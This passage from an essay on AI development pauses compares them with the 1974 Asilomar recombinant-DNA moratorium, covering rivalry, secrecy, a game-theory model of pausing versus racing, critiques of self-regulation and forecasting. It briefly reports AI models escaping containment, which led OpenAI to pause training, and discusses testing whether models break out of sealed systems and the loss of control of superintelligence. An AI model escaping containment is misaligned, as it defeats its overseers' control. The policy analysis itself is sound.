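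Abiri thinks this reasoning fails on its own terms, because a technological lead does not last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains only a brief advantage. But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion, because an executive whose company is only a few months ahead may fear that a halt of a few months would erase that lead.

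Rivalry between countries makes a long halt by any one of them less likely. It is less of an obstacle to a two-week pause, which would seldom change who is ahead.

Competition also encourages secrecy. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* contrasts the academic collaboration of the 1970s with AI companies that keep their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, gave few details of how it trained GPT-4, citing both competition and safety as reasons.

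The appeal to safety as a reason for secrecy may be sincere, since the physicists of 1940 restrained themselves by keeping results secret. But a biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium could get credit only by publishing the evidence, whereas a company can use a forbidden training method to improve a product without describing the method. Employees may still talk, as they did to Axios in November 2026, but outsiders can see much less of what AI companies do than biologists could see of one another's work.

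### What exactly would stop?

In the 1974 letter, biologists asked other scientists to defer experiments that they could recognise from a written plan, such as joining DNA from an animal virus to a plasmid. The 2023 open letter covered AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but people could disagree about what counted as more powerful. Training can also improve many abilities at once, so a halt meant to keep AI from getting better at hacking may delay improvements in medical research too.

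OpenAI partly avoided this problem in 2026 by defining its halts by the kind of training, or by where a model ran and what tools it could use. AI companies can evidently draw narrow boundaries. But a narrow halt in AI is easier to get around than the 1974 moratorium was, because a company may be able to reach the same capability through another kind of training.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, was much broader. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. This condition has the same weakness as the 2015 demand for broad societal consensus on germline editing, since nobody has authority to decide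 when it is met.

Berg doubted that Asilomar could be repeated, for similar reasons. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he considered whether another such meeting could resolve the controversies of the time. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes his view that a conference seeking consensus among contentious opinions would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". He later told Grace that several conferences on embryonic stem cells had failed because people talked past one another about when life begins.

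Some disputes about AI resemble the one over plasmids more than others do. Engineers can test whether a model breaks out of a sealed computer system, but they can't test how much power a few companies should have. If AI developers held a conference like Asilomar, they would therefore be more likely to agree on containment than on the distribution of power.

### When self-interest favours a pause

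Many critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to the October 2025 statement by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that a pause can still be in a country's own interest.

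In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that develops superintelligence first and keeps control of it scores 1. If its rival does so, the state scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states score −C. A winner that paused never loses control, while one that raced does so 15% of the time. Each state's expected score is:

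Expected score = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state would keep control if it won, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. The rival's chance is r.

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1). They each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, it wins about 82% of the time, given a low level of uncertainty about the technology that Roussel and colleagues use in one of their examples. Suppose too that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3). The formula gives one state these scores:

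| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The state should pause if it expects its rival to pause, and race if it expects its rival to race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Trust. With the other numbers unchanged, both states should race if C is below about 1.6 (Preemption). Both should pause, whatever the other does, if C is above about 8.9 (Safe Harmony).

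The result also depends on who is ahead. If one state would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and C is still 3, the leader should pause and the laggard should race. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion.

The model provides a counterexample to the claim that racing is always rational, but it relies on several favourable assumptions. In it, a pause removes all danger, and one of the two states still wins after both have paused. It therefore describes a delay that makes superintelligence safe, and is of little use for judging an indefinite halt. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model ignores domestic politics and change over time, and they expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

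In the model, the states also agree on how dangerous racing is. Two leading AI companies did not appear to agree on this in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that governments then set up. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Vance's speech in 2025 is evidence against their claim. Two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a halt.

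The model helps show when verification matters. In Safe Harmony, neither state needs to check on the other. In Trust, a state that wrongly believes its rival has paused gets the worst score in the table. Roussel and colleagues note that being unable to verify an agreement could prevent a moratorium even if both states wanted one. The biologists of 1974 could do without inspectors, but in 2026 the public learned of OpenAI's two-week pause from the company itself, after the pause had ended.

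### Does Asilomar teach the wrong lesson?

Some critics think AI companies have learned from Asilomar how to keep outsiders away. Green (2021) argues in *Technology Ethics in Action* that the biologists redefined genetic engineering as a technical problem that only they could credibly discuss. He sees the same move in AI companies' ethical principles and design checklists. One of his examples is a European Commission expert group on AI, where only four of the 52 members were ethicists. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger worked on "red lines" that AI should never cross, but industry representatives removed them from the group's guidelines.

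*CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that this narrowness had harmful consequences. The scientists at Asilomar planned for accidental escapes from laboratories but did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, and years of conflict over genetically modified crops followed. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

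Berg's committee proposed the conference when few people outside the field knew about the research, so Green goes too far when he writes that calls for public participation frightened biologists into organising it.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) defend the precedent in *Self-Regulation of Science*. They accept that the 2014 accidents and the funding pause seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but they argue from the history of the first NIH guidelines that self-regulation is feasible. Grace adds that Asilomar improved laboratory safety in general, because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microorganisms. So rules can protect the public even if the scientists who wrote them also wanted to protect themselves.

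The experiments turned out to be fairly safe, so Asilomar never showed what scientists would do about a severe danger. Grace was unsure whether they would have given up a large part of their research. She also illustrates how little partial precautions can achieve, using the example of a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month. Precautions that halve the chance of escape would prevent half the harm if the organism only caused stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. The same reasoning applies to AI if one escape could be catastrophic.

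A forecaster who accepts the critics' account should expect AI companies to define danger in terms their own staff can measure, and to prefer rules they administer themselves. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this fairly well, since the company itself decided when its models had reached a threshold and when its safeguards were good enough. The forecaster should also expect companies to stop mainly to prevent legislation. That fits less well, because OpenAI's halts followed failures to contain its models, although the wish to avoid legislation may have contributed.

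### Which predictions carry over?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology for purposes that don't require the two to be similar. Prediction does require similarity, so the biology cases are more useful for some forecasts about AI than for others.

The biology cases are most useful for predicting what form a halt would take. The 1974 signatories chose a few experiments with hazards they could describe, and left out eugenics and military uses. A joint halt by AI companies would probably also be short and cover a particular kind of training or a dangerous capability such as hacking. It would be less likely to address unemployment or the concentration of power, even if those worried the public more.

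The biology cases show that competitors sometimes stop together, but neither they nor Maas's catalogue of abandoned technologies can be used to estimate how likely restraint is among AI developers. OpenAI's own pauses are now better evidence than these older cases that one company will stop again. No comparable AI precedent exists for several companies stopping together, so anyone forecasting that still has to rely partly on the older cases.

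The biology cases suggest watching for a halt after an accident or an unexpected advance, but they are almost no help in predicting its date because the delay varies so much. Berg's committee met ten months after Boyer's talk, and the US government acted about three months after the accidents of 2014. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, so even a forecaster watching for the right event would have had no time to predict the halt.

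Whether a halt would hold depends on who imposed it. A single company can easily keep to a pause it chose and can end at will. A joint halt by several companies would probably be more fragile than the 1974 moratorium, because rivals could break it in secret and would have more to gain. It would also probably end soon after the companies had rules they could accept, since they would be as eager to resume work as the scientists at Asilomar were. Companies would be less free to break a government-imposed halt, but the 2014 pause suggests that such a halt could last much longer than officials first announced.
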